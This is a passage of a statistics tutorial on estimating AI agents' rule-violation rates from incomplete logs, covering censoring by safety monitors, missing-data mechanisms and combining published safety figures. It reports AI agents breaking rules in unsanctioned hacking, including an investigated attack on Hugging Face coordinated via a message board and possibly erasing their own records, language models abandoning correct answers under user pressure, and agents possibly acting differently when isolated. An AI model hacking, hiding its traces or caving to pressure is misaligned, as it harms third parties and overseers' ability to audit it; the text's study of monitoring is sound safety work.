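The Cox model assumes that the effect of access stays constant over the run, which may not hold. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, studied conversations in which a user pressed one of nine language models up to eight times to abandon a correct answer. The Cox model ranked conversations well by how soon the language model would give in, but its predicted probabilities were poor, with an average squared error of 0.34. Predicting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Parametric models in which the explanatory variables stretch or shrink time scored about 0.18. Li and colleagues attribute the Cox model's poor predictions to the constant-effect assumption, because their checks showed that the influence of shifts in the prompts' meaning changed over the conversation. The Cox model leaves the baseline risk unspecified, but that did not prevent errors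 from a wrong assumption about the effects.

Zeng and Lin (2007), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in semiparametric regression models with censored data*, covered a much wider range of models, including joint models of repeated measurements and event times. Such models could relate a suspicion score recorded at each step to the time of a violation. For the classes they studied, they proved that maximum likelihood estimates approach the true values as the data grow, have errors that follow a bell curve in large samples, and are as precise as possible. They concluded that there is "no reason, theoretical or numerical, not to use maximum likelihood estimation".

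The numerical part of that conclusion was too strong. In the accelerated failure time model, where the explanatory variables stretch or shrink time and the error distribution is unspecified, the likelihood has no maximum at any finite value of the parameters. Ma, Cheng and colleagues note in *Efficient AFT Model Estimation with Auxiliary Aggregate Information* that Zeng and Lin had pointed this out themselves. The usual remedy is to smooth the likelihood before maximizing it. Ma and colleagues describe Zeng and Lin's estimator for this model as potentially unstable and propose an alternative that depends less on the amount of smoothing.

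### When a monitor stops the run

All these methods rely on an assumption about why runs stop. As Ma and colleagues state it, the time of the event and the time at which observation would stop are independent given the explanatory variables, and the distribution of stopping times does not depend on the parameters of interest. Kaplan and Meier wrote that in practice independence "deserves careful scrutiny". A time limit set in advance satisfies it, but a crash may not if agents that try risky commands crash more often.

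A monitor that halts suspicious runs violates, by design, the assumption that halted runs resemble those that continue. *ProbGuard* (2026) uses the part of a response that a language model has already produced to estimate the probability that the full response will be unsafe, so that the system can stop it. Li and colleagues turned one of their models into a monitor that flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer. The better such a monitor works, the more the halted runs differ from the rest.

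In the table of 1,000 runs, the Kaplan–Meier estimate implies that about 23 of the 474 stopped runs (4.8%) would have broken a rule by hour 3. The auditor can replace the 4.8% with other assumed shares.

| Share of stopped runs that would have broken a rule | Risk by hour 3 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.6% |
| 4.8% (Kaplan–Meier) | 6.9% |
| 20% | 14.1% |
| 50% | 28.3% |
| 100% | 52.0% |

The estimate can also be too high. If staff stop runs that are going well because the result is already clear, the remaining runs are worse than average.

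Studying the table of 1,000 runs more closely cannot reveal which row is right. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any pattern of events and stops, some model with independent causes reproduces it exactly. For the 1,000 runs, that model has hourly violation risks of 1%, 2% and 4%, and stops 19% of the remaining runs at the end of hour 1 and 36% at the end of hour 2. It fits perfectly whether a clock or an excellent monitor stopped the runs. A good fit is therefore no evidence of independence, though Tsiatis noted that researchers often treated it as such. In one version of his numerical example, 37% of a population would survive a disease to age 10 if it were the only cause of death, but an analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%, even with unlimited data.

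The lowest and highest figures in the table, 4.6% and 52%, are Peterson's bounds, which date from 1976. The lower bound counts only observed violations. The upper bound adds every run that stopped earlier, as if each had been about to break a rule. The bounds require no assumption about why runs stopped, and more runs of the same kind would not bring them closer together. Bedford and Meilijson explain in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* that the bounds are the best possible at any single time but not for the whole curve. For example, the risk cannot be 10% at both hour 2 and hour 3, because the 20 violations the auditor saw in hour 3 must raise it by at least two percentage points. Yet 10% is within the bounds at both hours, since the bounds at hour 2 are 2.6% and 50%.

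### Narrowing the bounds

Knowing why each run stopped can narrow the bounds considerably. Suppose the logs show that the monitor halted 40 runs in hour 1 and 60 in hour 2, and that fixed time limits stopped the other 374. The auditor can treat the time limits as independent of the outcome and apply the extreme assumptions only to the 100 halted runs. The bounds are then 6.3% and 17.5%. However, developers may not record the reasons, or may record them unreliably. Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on causal effects for cases where some stops are related to the outcome, others are not, and the mix is unknown. Some of their bounds depend on a number that the analyst chooses and can vary.

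If the monitor halts runs based on a recorded score, the auditor can also compare each halted run with runs that had the same score and continued. Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, adjust for measured causes of stopping in this way, then test how much the result would change if some dependence between stopping and the outcome remained. But if the monitor halts every run above a threshold, the auditor has no continued runs to compare those with. The developer could let a random tenth of the runs above the threshold continue in an isolated copy of the environment, where a violation would do no harm, although agents that noticed the isolation might behave differently.

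Extra modelling assumptions can also replace the independence assumption. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that explanatory variables can overcome Tsiatis's result under certain conditions, including that they act on the risks in a specified way, such as multiplying the hazards. *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) leaves the stopping process almost unrestricted and combines Peterson's bounds across values of the explanatory variables. This gives a range, instead of a single estimate, for an effect such as that of internet access.

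Analysts sometimes create dependent censoring themselves. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested whether agents make more errors late in a long task. To rule out the influence of earlier mistakes, the researchers stopped counting a run's steps after its first error of any kind. The rate of one type of error rose about twelvefold, from three in 2,682 steps before step 200 to five in 385 steps afterwards. The later rate covers only runs with no earlier errors. Those may be the more reliable runs, so the rise across all runs could have been larger. The researchers called the result "complementary evidence, not a test" because it rests on so few errors.

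### Sampling budgets as censoring

An evaluator who decides how long to keep testing can make the independence assumption true by design. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) count how many responses a language model gives to a prompt before one is unsafe. If each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe and the budget is ten responses, nearly every record will be right-censored. The evaluator cannot treat such a prompt as safe, because a product with millions of users will receive similar prompts far more than ten times.

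Davidov and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how many responses it takes for a prompt to produce an unsafe one, rather than estimating the exact number. They choose the bound so that for about 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than the bound. They first train a model to predict the number from the prompt, then correct its predictions using other prompts. They select each of these other prompts with some probability, and generate a set number of responses only for those selected. A selected prompt that had a one-in-five chance of selection counts five times, to stand in for similar prompts that were not selected.

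The evaluators have to fix the chances and the numbers of responses before they see any output. If they stopped early on prompts that looked safe, or kept going on those that looked dangerous, the stopping point would depend on the responses and the guarantee would fail. The responses to a single prompt need not be independent, so the method can cover an attacker who adapts each attempt to the previous one.

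In a test with about 30 million responses from a small Llama model, the method stayed close to the 90% target at every budget. A simpler scheme, which set each prompt's limit at random without regard to the prompt, gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. A classifier labeled responses as toxic or not, so the bounds apply to what it flags, which may differ from what people would consider unsafe. The method also requires new prompts to resemble those used for the correction.

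The 90% is an average over all prompts and does not hold for prompts chosen for their bounds. If a developer picked the prompts with the highest bounds and advertised them as safe, the bounds could be wrong for far more than 10% of them.

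## What if some logs are missing altogether?

A run that hits its time limit leaves a partial log, but other runs leave nothing an auditor can read. A server may crash before it saves the log, a storage quota may delete the largest files, or a search through millions of transcripts may miss the one that matters, as happened with the fourth of Anthropic's break-ins. The auditor can count the missing logs by comparing the surviving logs with a separate list of runs, such as billing records. It is harder to judge what the missing logs would have shown, and that depends on why they are missing.

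### Three kinds of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore why data are missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases. Suppose 50,000 of the invented developer's million logs are missing, and the auditor has a list of the length of every run.

Logs are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the runs, as when a disk holding an arbitrary 5% of them fails. The surviving logs are then a random sample, so the violation rate among them is right on average.

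Logs are missing at random if, among runs of the same length, violating and clean runs are equally likely to lose their logs. A storage quota that mostly deletes long logs satisfies this condition, because the auditor's list shows which runs were long. Despite the name, logs that are missing at random can differ greatly from the rest.

Logs are missing not at random if their absence depends on what they contained, even among runs of the same length. This would happen if agents that break rules also tend to crash the machine that stores their logs, or if staff deleted logs because they were embarrassing.

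The storage quota might have this effect on the developer's data:

| Kind of run | Runs | Surviving logs | Violations in surviving logs | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 900,000 | 882,000 | 8,820 | 1% |
| Long | 100,000 | 68,000 | 13,600 | 20% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 22,420 | 2.4% |

The overall rate among the surviving logs is 2.4%, but the true rate is 2.9%. The rates for short and long runs are still correct, so the auditor can recover the true rate by weighting each one by that group's share of the runs on the list (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%).

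### Why likelihood can ignore the cause

The same correction comes out of the likelihood. Let θ stand for the violation rates and φ for the chances that a log goes missing. A run with a surviving log contributes

P(outcome | length; θ) × P(log survives | length, outcome; φ).

For a run without a log, the auditor has to add up the two possible outcomes:

P(violation | length; θ) × P(log missing | length, violation; φ) + P(clean | length; θ) × P(log missing | length, clean; φ).

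If the logs are missing at random, the chance of a missing log is the same in both terms and can be taken outside the sum. The remaining terms are the probabilities of a violation and of a clean run, which add up to 1. The run therefore contributes only P(log missing | length; φ), which does not depend on θ. The full likelihood is then the product of a factor that contains only θ, built from the surviving logs, and a factor that contains only φ. The auditor can maximise the first factor without knowing why any log is missing. If the logs are missing not at random, the chance of a missing log differs between the two terms, so the likelihood does not separate in this way and the auditor cannot estimate θ without considering φ.

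Rubin also required the two sets of parameters to be distinct, meaning that any value of θ could occur with any value of φ. If engineers knew that logs go missing exactly twice as often as agents break rules, the number of missing logs would be evidence about the violation rate, and an auditor who ignored that number would lose information.

Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, found that statisticians had been using the term for two different conditions. Rubin's condition concerns only the gaps that actually occurred, while most later authors want it to hold for every gap that could have occurred. Suppose a system deletes the logs of its worst violations, but in one quarter no run was that bad and every log survived. That quarter's data satisfy Rubin's condition but not the later one. Rubin's condition is enough for judging which violation rates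 best predict the data at hand. An auditor who wants a 95% interval needs the stronger condition, because the interval describes how a method would perform over many quarters. Seaman and colleagues also recommend taking standard errors from the curvature of the likelihood for the actual data, because the average curvature predicted by theory can be wrong unless the data are missing completely at random.

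### Weighting the surviving logs

An auditor can also correct for missing logs without a likelihood, by using inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds of run whose logs are more often missing. In the table, 98% of short logs and 68% of long logs survive. Each surviving log is weighted by one divided by its chance of survival, so a short log counts as 1.02 runs and a long one as 1.47. The estimated number of violations is 8,820/0.98 + 13,600/0.68 = 29,000, or 2.9% of all runs. The weighted average is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is right on average because a run with a 68% chance of appearing in the data counts 1/0.68 times when it appears.

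Weighting fails if some kind of run never leaves a log, and it is imprecise if that kind of run only very rarely does. If only one long log in 1,000 survived, each violation in a surviving long log would count as 1,000, so finding one more or one fewer would noticeably change the estimate.

With only two kinds of run, weighting and averaging give the same answer. With many features, the auditor needs a model, either of the violation rate or of the chance that a log survives, and either model may be wrong. A doubly robust estimator uses both models and is right in large samples if at least one of them is. It starts from the violation rate m that the first model predicts for each run, then corrects the prediction using the surviving logs:

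estimate = average over all runs of m + (R/π) × (outcome − m),

where π is the modelled chance of survival, and R is 1 if the log survives and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the auditor uses the right survival chances for the logs but wrongly predicts a 2% violation rate for every run, or 20,000 violations in total. The surviving short logs contain 8,820 fewer violations than predicted, which weighting scales up to 9,000 fewer. The surviving long logs contain 12,240 more, which weighting scales up to 18,000 more. Adding these corrections to the prediction gives 29,000, the correct number. If the auditor instead predicts the right rates (1% and 20%) but wrongly assumes that 95% of both kinds of log survive, the corrections are zero and the estimate is again 29,000. If both models are wrong, the estimate is 23,600, a rate of 2.4%, which is the same as with no correction. The method offers no protection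 when logs are missing not at random, because both models use only what the auditor can see.

### Robins and Ritov's objection

Factoring the likelihood makes each log's chance of survival irrelevant. Robins and Ritov (1997), in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, argued that this can be a serious defect. They considered a study in which the analyst knows each record's chance of selection, which depends on many features. *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (2012) gives a simple version in which the outcome is yes or no, selection is independent of the outcome once the features are known, and the goal is to estimate the average outcome.

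In a hypothetical example, a developer's logging system keeps each run's log with a known probability that depends on 100 yes/no features of the run. There are about 10^30 combinations of features, so nearly every run has a unique combination. Half of 10,000 runs are risky, with a violation rate of 10%, and the system keeps one in ten of their logs. The other half never have violations, and the system keeps nine in ten of their logs. The features determine which runs are risky, but in a way too complicated for the analyst to work out from the data.

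The system keeps about 500 logs of risky runs, which contain 50 violations, and 4,500 logs of safe runs. A likelihood analysis that doesn't restrict how the violation rate depends on the features has to estimate the discarded runs' rates from similar-looking kept runs. Since risky and safe runs look alike to the analyst, the estimate ends up near 50/5,000, or 1%. Weighting gives the true rate of 5% without requiring the analyst to understand the pattern. Each of the 50 violations had a one-in-ten chance of being kept, so it counts ten times, which gives 500 violations in 10,000 runs.

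More data would eventually reveal any fixed pattern, but the analyst cannot say in advance how much is enough. Robins and Ritov showed that no estimator can guarantee a given accuracy at a given sample size for every pattern unless it uses the selection probabilities. Maximum likelihood does not use them, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that any method that obeys the likelihood principle (that all the evidence in the data lies in the likelihood) must reach the same conclusion whatever those probabilities are. Robins and Ritov also proved that statisticians who ignore the probabilities cannot construct intervals that both shrink as samples grow and contain the truth in at least 95% of the trials they analyse over a career. They derived an interval that uses the probabilities and does both.

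Defenders of likelihood can reply that the failure comes from leaving a function of many features unspecified, which most models do not do. Zhang and Rockette (2006), in *Semiparametric maximum likelihood for missing covariates in parametric regression*, studied data in which every record has an outcome but some lack an explanatory variable, and the chance of a gap depends only on the outcome. Their likelihood omits the probabilities of a gap and leaves the distribution of the explanatory variable unspecified. The estimates still approach the true values and, in the linear and Poisson models they examined, are as precise as possible. This works because a formula with a few parameters links the outcome to the explanatory variable, so the estimates will be wrong if that formula is wrong.

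Bayesian statisticians can instead change their starting assumptions. A Bayesian analysis that ignores the selection process usually treats the violation rate and the chance of selection as unrelated functions. With many features, two such functions will almost always be nearly uncorrelated. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (Linero, 2021) showed that, for many problems, this amounts to assuming before seeing any data that selection bias is close to zero. Linero builds models that allow for a realistic amount of bias. In the example above, the analyst could let the predicted violation rate depend on the selection probability, which would immediately separate the risky runs from the safe ones. This fixes the Bayesian analysis but largely concedes Robins and Ritov's point, since the analyst now uses the selection probabilities.

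When someone has selected the logs with known probabilities, an auditor should use those probabilities. Logs lost by accident are harder to handle because nobody knows how likely each one was to be lost. The auditor has to estimate those probabilities from the same 100 features, and weighting is then limited by the same shortage of similar runs.

### How wrong can the published rate be?

Now suppose the developer's published 2.9% is the rate among 950,000 surviving logs, and the auditor does not know why the other 50,000 are missing. The surviving logs contain 27,550 violations. If none of the missing runs broke a rule, the true rate is 2.8%. If all of them did, there were 77,550 violations and the rate is 7.8%. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere between these bounds. The gap between them always equals the share of logs that are missing, here five percentage points,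 however many runs there are.

If the violation rate in the missing logs is ten times as high, at 29%, those logs contain 14,500 violations and the true overall rate is 4.2%. An analyst who treats the surviving logs as a random sample would calculate a standard error of less than 0.02 percentage points and report a 95% interval of about 2.87% to 2.93%, well below the true rate.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for this kind of error. Let G be 1 for a run with a violation and 0 for a clean one. Let R be 1 if the log survives and 0 if it does not, and let f be the share that survive. The rate among surviving logs is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting the true rate, which is the average of G, gives

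error = (average of RG − average of R × average of G)/f.

The part in brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for that of G, and dividing by f, gives Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

The three factors measure how selective the gaps are, how much is missing, and how much the runs vary. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any pattern of gaps as long as the surviving records are accurate.

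In the example, the error is 2.9% − 4.205%, or −0.01305. The second factor is √(0.05/0.95) = 0.229, and σ is √(0.04205 × 0.95795) = 0.201, so the correlation must be −0.283. To see what this does to the value of the data, compare it with a random sample of m runs, with every log intact. The average squared error of such a sample is about σ²/m. Setting that equal to the square of Meng's error, ρ² × ((1 − f)/f) × σ², makes σ² cancel and leaves

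m = (f/(1 − f)) × (1/ρ²) = 19/0.0803 ≈ 237.

The 950,000 logs tell the auditor about as much about the overall violation rate as 237 logs from runs picked at random. The figure depends heavily on what is in the missing logs:

| Violation rate in missing logs | True overall rate | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 12,700 |
| 5.8% (twice the published rate) | 3.0% | 14,000 |
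| 14.5% (five times) | 3.5% | 1,000 |
| 29% (ten times) | 4.2% | 237 |
| 100% | 7.8% | 30 |

The formula for m does not include the total number of runs. If the developer had 100 million runs with the same share missing and the same tenfold difference, the surviving 95 million logs would still be worth only about 237 randomly sampled ones. The reported interval would be ten times narrower but centered on the same wrong value. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

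Higher coverage reduces the error, but less than one might expect. The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) says that a 99% sample will have almost no error even if its selection is somewhat biased, but that with less coverage even a small bias is very hard to overcome. With 99% of the logs and the same tenfold difference, the developer's rate would be off by about 0.26 points, and the 990,000 logs would be about as accurate as a random sample of 4,500.

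Meng's example was polling for the 2016 US presidential election. After the votes were counted, he used a large survey to calculate that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so was about −0.005. Even with a correlation this small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. Pollsters could not have calculated the correlation beforehand, because R equals 1 for everyone in a sample, so the sample alone cannot show how R relates to anything. Meng suggests using correlations from past elections as a guide to future ones. An auditor might similarly use the correlation from an earlier quarter whose missing logs the developer later recovered.

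Investigating a few of the missing runs can be far more useful than collecting more of the surviving logs. Suppose the auditor picks 200 of the 50,000 missing runs at random and can establish from network records what happened in each. If 58 of them broke a rule, the estimated rate among missing runs is 29%, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Missing runs are only a twentieth of the total, so the standard error of the overall rate is 0.16 points. The auditor could then report a range of about 3.9% to 4.5% instead of 2.8% to 7.8%. This narrower range is justified only if the 200 runs are chosen at random and the auditor can establish what happened in nearly all of them.

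### Why the surviving logs cannot settle the matter

An auditor can't tell whether logs are missing at random from the percentages of runs with violating, clean and missing logs alone. In the developer's data, 2.755% of runs have a log with a violation, 92.245% have a clean log and 5% have none. One explanation is that the violation rate is 2.9% and every log has a 5% chance of going missing. Another is that the rate is 4.2%, and that about 3.7% of clean runs and 34.4% of violating runs lose their logs. Both explanations produce the same three percentages, so they have the same likelihood.

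Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that any fitted model in which data are missing not at random can be converted into one in which they are missing at random and which fits exactly as well. The original model has two parts. One describes which records survive and what they contain, and the other predicts the contents of the missing records. The proof keeps the first part and replaces the second with the predictions that would follow if the data were missing at random. This doesn't change the fit, because the observed data can't be used to check predictions about missing records. Tsiatis's theorem about runs that stop early is similar, in that a model with independent causes can always match the data.

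According to Molenberghs and colleagues, a test of whether data are missing at random is valid only if its model of the alternative is correct, and the data can confirm only that this model fits the surviving records. An auditor who reports that the logs "passed" such a test has therefore given very little evidence that they are missing at random.

### What extra assumptions can buy

Some assumptions do allow an estimate when logs are missing not at random. The most useful kind involves an instrument, a feature that affects the outcome but has no effect of its own on whether the record survives. Internet access might qualify, if it makes violations more likely but does not otherwise affect logging. Suppose the auditor sees these counts:

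| Internet access | Runs | Logs with a violation | Clean logs | Missing logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 10,000 | 92 | 9,408 | 500 |
| On | 10,000 | 552 | 8,448 | 1,000 |

If clean runs lose their logs equally often with and without access, and the same is true of violating runs, the auditor has four unknowns (two violation rates and two chances of losing a log) and four independent numbers in the table. The only solution is that the violation rates are 2% without access and 12% with it, and that 4% of clean runs and 54% of violating runs lose their logs. Among the surviving logs, the violation rates are 1.0% and 6.1%, about half the true rates.

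Internet access could also cause missing logs directly, for example by overloading the logging server. If it did so equally for clean and violating runs, the logs would be missing at random and the rates of 1.0% and 6.1% would be correct. The table would look the same under either explanation, so the auditor can only choose between them by knowing how the logging system works.

Liu, Li and Qin (2022), in *Full-Semiparametric-Likelihood-Based Inference for Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, build such assumptions into a semi-parametric likelihood. They use a logistic formula in which the chance that an outcome is missing can depend on the outcome itself as well as on the observed features. The parameter γ measures the dependence on the outcome, and when γ = 0 the data are missing at random. In the developer's case with the tenfold violation rate, the odds of losing the log are about 14 times as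 high for a violating run as for a clean one, so γ is about 2.6. Liu and colleagues also assume a formula for how the outcome depends on the features among complete records, which the analyst can check against the data. They assume no formula for the distribution of the features and estimate it with Owen's weights.

The method estimates γ by comparing the features of complete and incomplete records, so the auditor must know the features of every run, including those without logs. When the data identify γ and the assumptions hold, the estimates are as precise as possible and likelihood ratios give valid confidence intervals.

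Whether the data identify γ can depend on small details of the formulas. Suppose the outcome is a score that follows a bell curve in the complete records, with constant spread. If the average score rises in a straight line with the features, no amount of data can identify γ, but the data do identify it if the average follows a curve with a squared term. An auditor without an instrument could therefore base conclusions about 50,000 unseen logs on a slight bend in a curve fitted to the logs that are available. Such an estimate is best treated as one scenario among several and reported with the bounds.

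### Checking coverage against a second record

For most of its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR worked with a small and unrepresentative part of the logs. On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for keywords associated with the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web domain. This search could have missed agents that contributed to the attack without using any of those words.

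METR could check the selection against a separate record, the message board the agents had used. Investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and METR at first found the writers of only three among its transcripts. A closer search by OpenAI found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate (six out of 15 is 40%, with a standard error of 13 points), so OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of agent activity. With about 70% missing, the upper and lower bounds on the share of all activity that was of a given kind are about 70 points apart.

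OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, which returned every benchmark transcript from the week of the attack that mentioned the board's location. Some of the original 285 were among them. METR drew another 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that posted them. For six, it identified the likely agent but not the action, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing. It could not trace the last one at all.

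METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of activity on the board. The sample supports a figure above 95%, because if the true share were 95%, a sample of 100 messages would include at most one untraced message only about 4% of the time. But the sample doesn't establish whether the share is closer to 97% or 99%. Agents also appear in the sample in proportion to how much they wrote, so an agent that only read the board could not appear. The board was an incomplete record too, because agents had other ways to communicate. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the messages agents passed through the same software, and METR's scans suggested that only a small minority went elsewhere.

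The larger dataset changed METR's findings as well as its coverage. The investigators discovered the altered logs only on the third visit, when they had the new transcripts.

METR estimated that resets of the agents' isolated environments had erased the records of 3% to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board. If the resets were random technical faults, this would be a minor loss. But METR saw weak circumstantial evidence that the agents' own hacking had caused some of them. If so, the records are not missing at random, and the surviving transcripts understate how much the agents hacked.

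## When can a summary replace the raw logs?

METR could improve its estimates by asking OpenAI for more transcripts, but an auditor who receives only totals has no records to reweight or check. Some statistical models can be fitted just as well without the records, because two or three numbers determine the whole likelihood, but for others no short summary is enough.

### Sufficient statistics

A summary is sufficient for a model if it keeps everything the data can reveal about the model's parameters. The factorisation theorem, due to Ronald Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, gives a test. A statistic T is sufficient exactly when the likelihood splits into

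L(θ) = g(T, θ) × h(data),

where h does not contain θ. Since h multiplies the likelihood by the same amount for every θ, it has no influence on which values fit best.

In the coin model, the likelihood of k violations in n runs, in the order they happened, is p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), which depends on the data only through k and n. An auditor who knows only that nine of AISI's 43 runs were bad can therefore draw the same likelihood curve as one who has read all 43 transcripts. The auditor needs both numbers, because the rate alone does not give a standard error.

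A statistic is sufficient only for a particular model, and the auditor may need the rest of the data to check whether that model is right. Under the coin model, all 563,921,995 possible orders of nine bad and 34 clean runs are equally likely. The nine bad runs are consecutive in only 35 of them, about one in 16 million. An auditor would conclude from such a streak that something had changed during the exercise, but could not detect the streak from the figures 9 and 43 alone.

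Richer models need longer summaries. If the violation rate differs between short and long runs, the auditor needs the number of runs and violations of each kind. For the logistic curve, with a and b as before, the likelihood is

e^(a × V + b × S) ÷ the product over all runs of (1 + e^(a + b × ln(task length))),

where V is the number of violations and S is the sum of ln(task length) over the runs with violations. The developer could publish V, S and the number of runs at each length, and the auditor could fit the curve exactly as if they had every log.

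S is easy to calculate from the average log length of the violating runs, which a developer might not think to publish. In *Integration of Individual Participant and Aggregate Data Under Dataset Shift*, Huang, Qin and Huang (2026) compared the kinds of summary that researchers combine with raw records. Averages of the explanatory variables for each outcome, such as the average log length of violating runs and of clean runs, improved precision more than average outcomes for each subgroup, such as the violation rate of long runs.

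A summary that is not sufficient can still be useful. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) shows that a summary contains at most as much information as the full data, and exactly as much only if it is sufficient. Suppose the developer sorts its runs into batches of ten of the same kind and publishes only how many batches contained a violation. For short runs, with a violation rate of 1%, these counts retain about 96% of the information about the rate, because two violations rarely fall in the same batch. For long runs, with a rate of 20%, they retain only 30%, so the auditor would need more than three times as many runs for the same precision.

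### Why open functions need long summaries

The hourly table of runs at risk and violations is another sufficient statistic. The likelihood for the three hourly risks depends on the logs only through those six counts, so they can replace 1,000 logs if the auditor needs only a Kaplan–Meier curve in whole hours. For a curve in continuous time, the table needs a row for every distinct violation time, so it grows with the data.

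Whether a short summary can replace the raw logs can depend on whether a single parameter is known. Suppose one pair of runs had violations after one and five hours, and another pair after two and four. If the hazard is constant, the number of violations and the total time are sufficient, and both pairs have two violations in six hours. If the hazard rises in proportion to time, the likelihood depends on the sum of the squared times, which is 26 for the first pair and 20 for the second. If the hazard follows an unknown power of time, the auditor needs the sum for every possible power, which requires the full list of times.

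The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem describes when this happens. For independent records from the same distribution, and under some technical conditions, a sufficient statistic can stay the same length as the sample grows only if the model is an exponential family. These are the models whose probabilities have the form

f(x) = h(x) × e^(η(θ) × T(x) − A(θ)),

or the same with several such products in the exponent. Multiplying the probabilities of many records adds up their values of T(x), so the sums are sufficient. Coin flips, bell curves and constant hazards all belong to exponential families. For other models, as *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) explains, the length of any sufficient statistic increases with the sample size.

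One condition of the theorem is that the range of possible values does not depend on the parameter. This condition fails if runs are equally likely to end at any moment up to an unknown limit. The length of the longest run is then sufficient for that limit, although the model is not an exponential family. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys left this condition out of his book, which makes his version of the theorem wrong.

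Semi-parametric models usually lie well outside the exponential families. When the analyst assumes only that the data come from some continuous distribution, the sufficient statistic is the sorted list of all the observations, so the auditor can discard only the order of the runs. Fraser's *Completeness of Order Statistics* recounts this result before proving that it holds under weaker assumptions. An auditor who wants to use Owen's weights on a continuous measurement, or estimate the baseline hazard in a Cox model, therefore can't expect a few published numbers to replace the logs. The hourly table is short because it replaces an unknown function with three unknown risks.

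### Combining published estimates

An auditor interested in one parameter often doesn't need a sufficient statistic. In large samples, the logarithm of the profile likelihood is approximately a parabola, which the auditor can draw from an estimate and its standard error. The auditor can also add the parabolas from several studies without seeing their data.

Lin and Zeng (2010), in *On the relative efficiency of using summary statistics versus individual-level data*, showed that for all commonly used parametric and semi-parametric models, pooling the original records is no more precise than combining the published estimates, provided that the samples are large. The effect of interest must also be the same in every study, the published estimates must come from maximum likelihood, and each study must have its own nuisance parameters. These are unknowns that the analyst has to allow for but is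 not interested in, such as the baseline violation rate.

The proof assumes that no two studies share a nuisance parameter, so the analyst can maximise each study's likelihood over its own nuisance parameters separately. The log profile likelihood for all the studies together is then the sum of the studies' individual log profile likelihoods, so no information is lost. Slud, Vonta and Kagan (2018), in *Combining estimators of a common parameter across samples*, noted that Lin and Zeng had not covered nuisance parameters that are functions, and extended the proof to them.

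Suppose two developers each estimate how much internet access raises the log odds of a violation. One finds 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and the other finds 1.4 with a standard error of 0.4. The auditor weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, which gives weights of 25 and 6.25. The combined estimate is 1.08, an almost threefold increase in the odds, with a standard error of 1/√31.25, or 0.18.

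With several parameters, the auditor needs the covariance matrix, which shows the variance of each estimate and how the errors in different estimates move together. Suppose a developer publishes the a and b of its logistic curve with standard errors of 0.5 and 0.1. The auditor calculates the log odds of a violation on a 160-minute task as a + 5.08 × b. If the errors in a and b have a correlation of −0.95, which is common because a steeper line usually starts lower, the result has a standard error of 0.16. An auditor who assumed the correlation was zero would get 0.71.

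### Do safety reports meet the conditions?

The published figures described earlier have several shortcomings, the first being that they rarely measure the same effect. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in one hacking exercise, while Anthropic searched its transcripts for serious break-ins. Both counts concern Claude models, but they estimate different quantities, so no weighted average of them would be meaningful.

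Nuisance parameters are often shared too. Anthropic had Claude review the transcripts its scan had flagged. If a developer used the same AI reviewer every quarter, the reviewer's unknown error rate would affect all the counts, and the likelihood would no longer split into separate parts. In an example from Slud and colleagues, two samples have the same centre and the same degree of lopsidedness, but one is twice as spread out. Separate estimates of the centre keep 98% of the information in the pooled records when the distribution is very lopsided, but 9% when it is only slightly lopsided. Slud and colleagues therefore recommend that studies also publish estimates of any nuisance parameters they might share with other studies, along with the variances.

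Some reports contain no usable estimate. AISI's figure of nine in 43 gives readers both an estimate and a standard error, but Anthropic's public statement that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research gave them neither. Covariance matrices come only from fitted models with several parameters, and a developer that publishes incident counts may never have fitted such a model.

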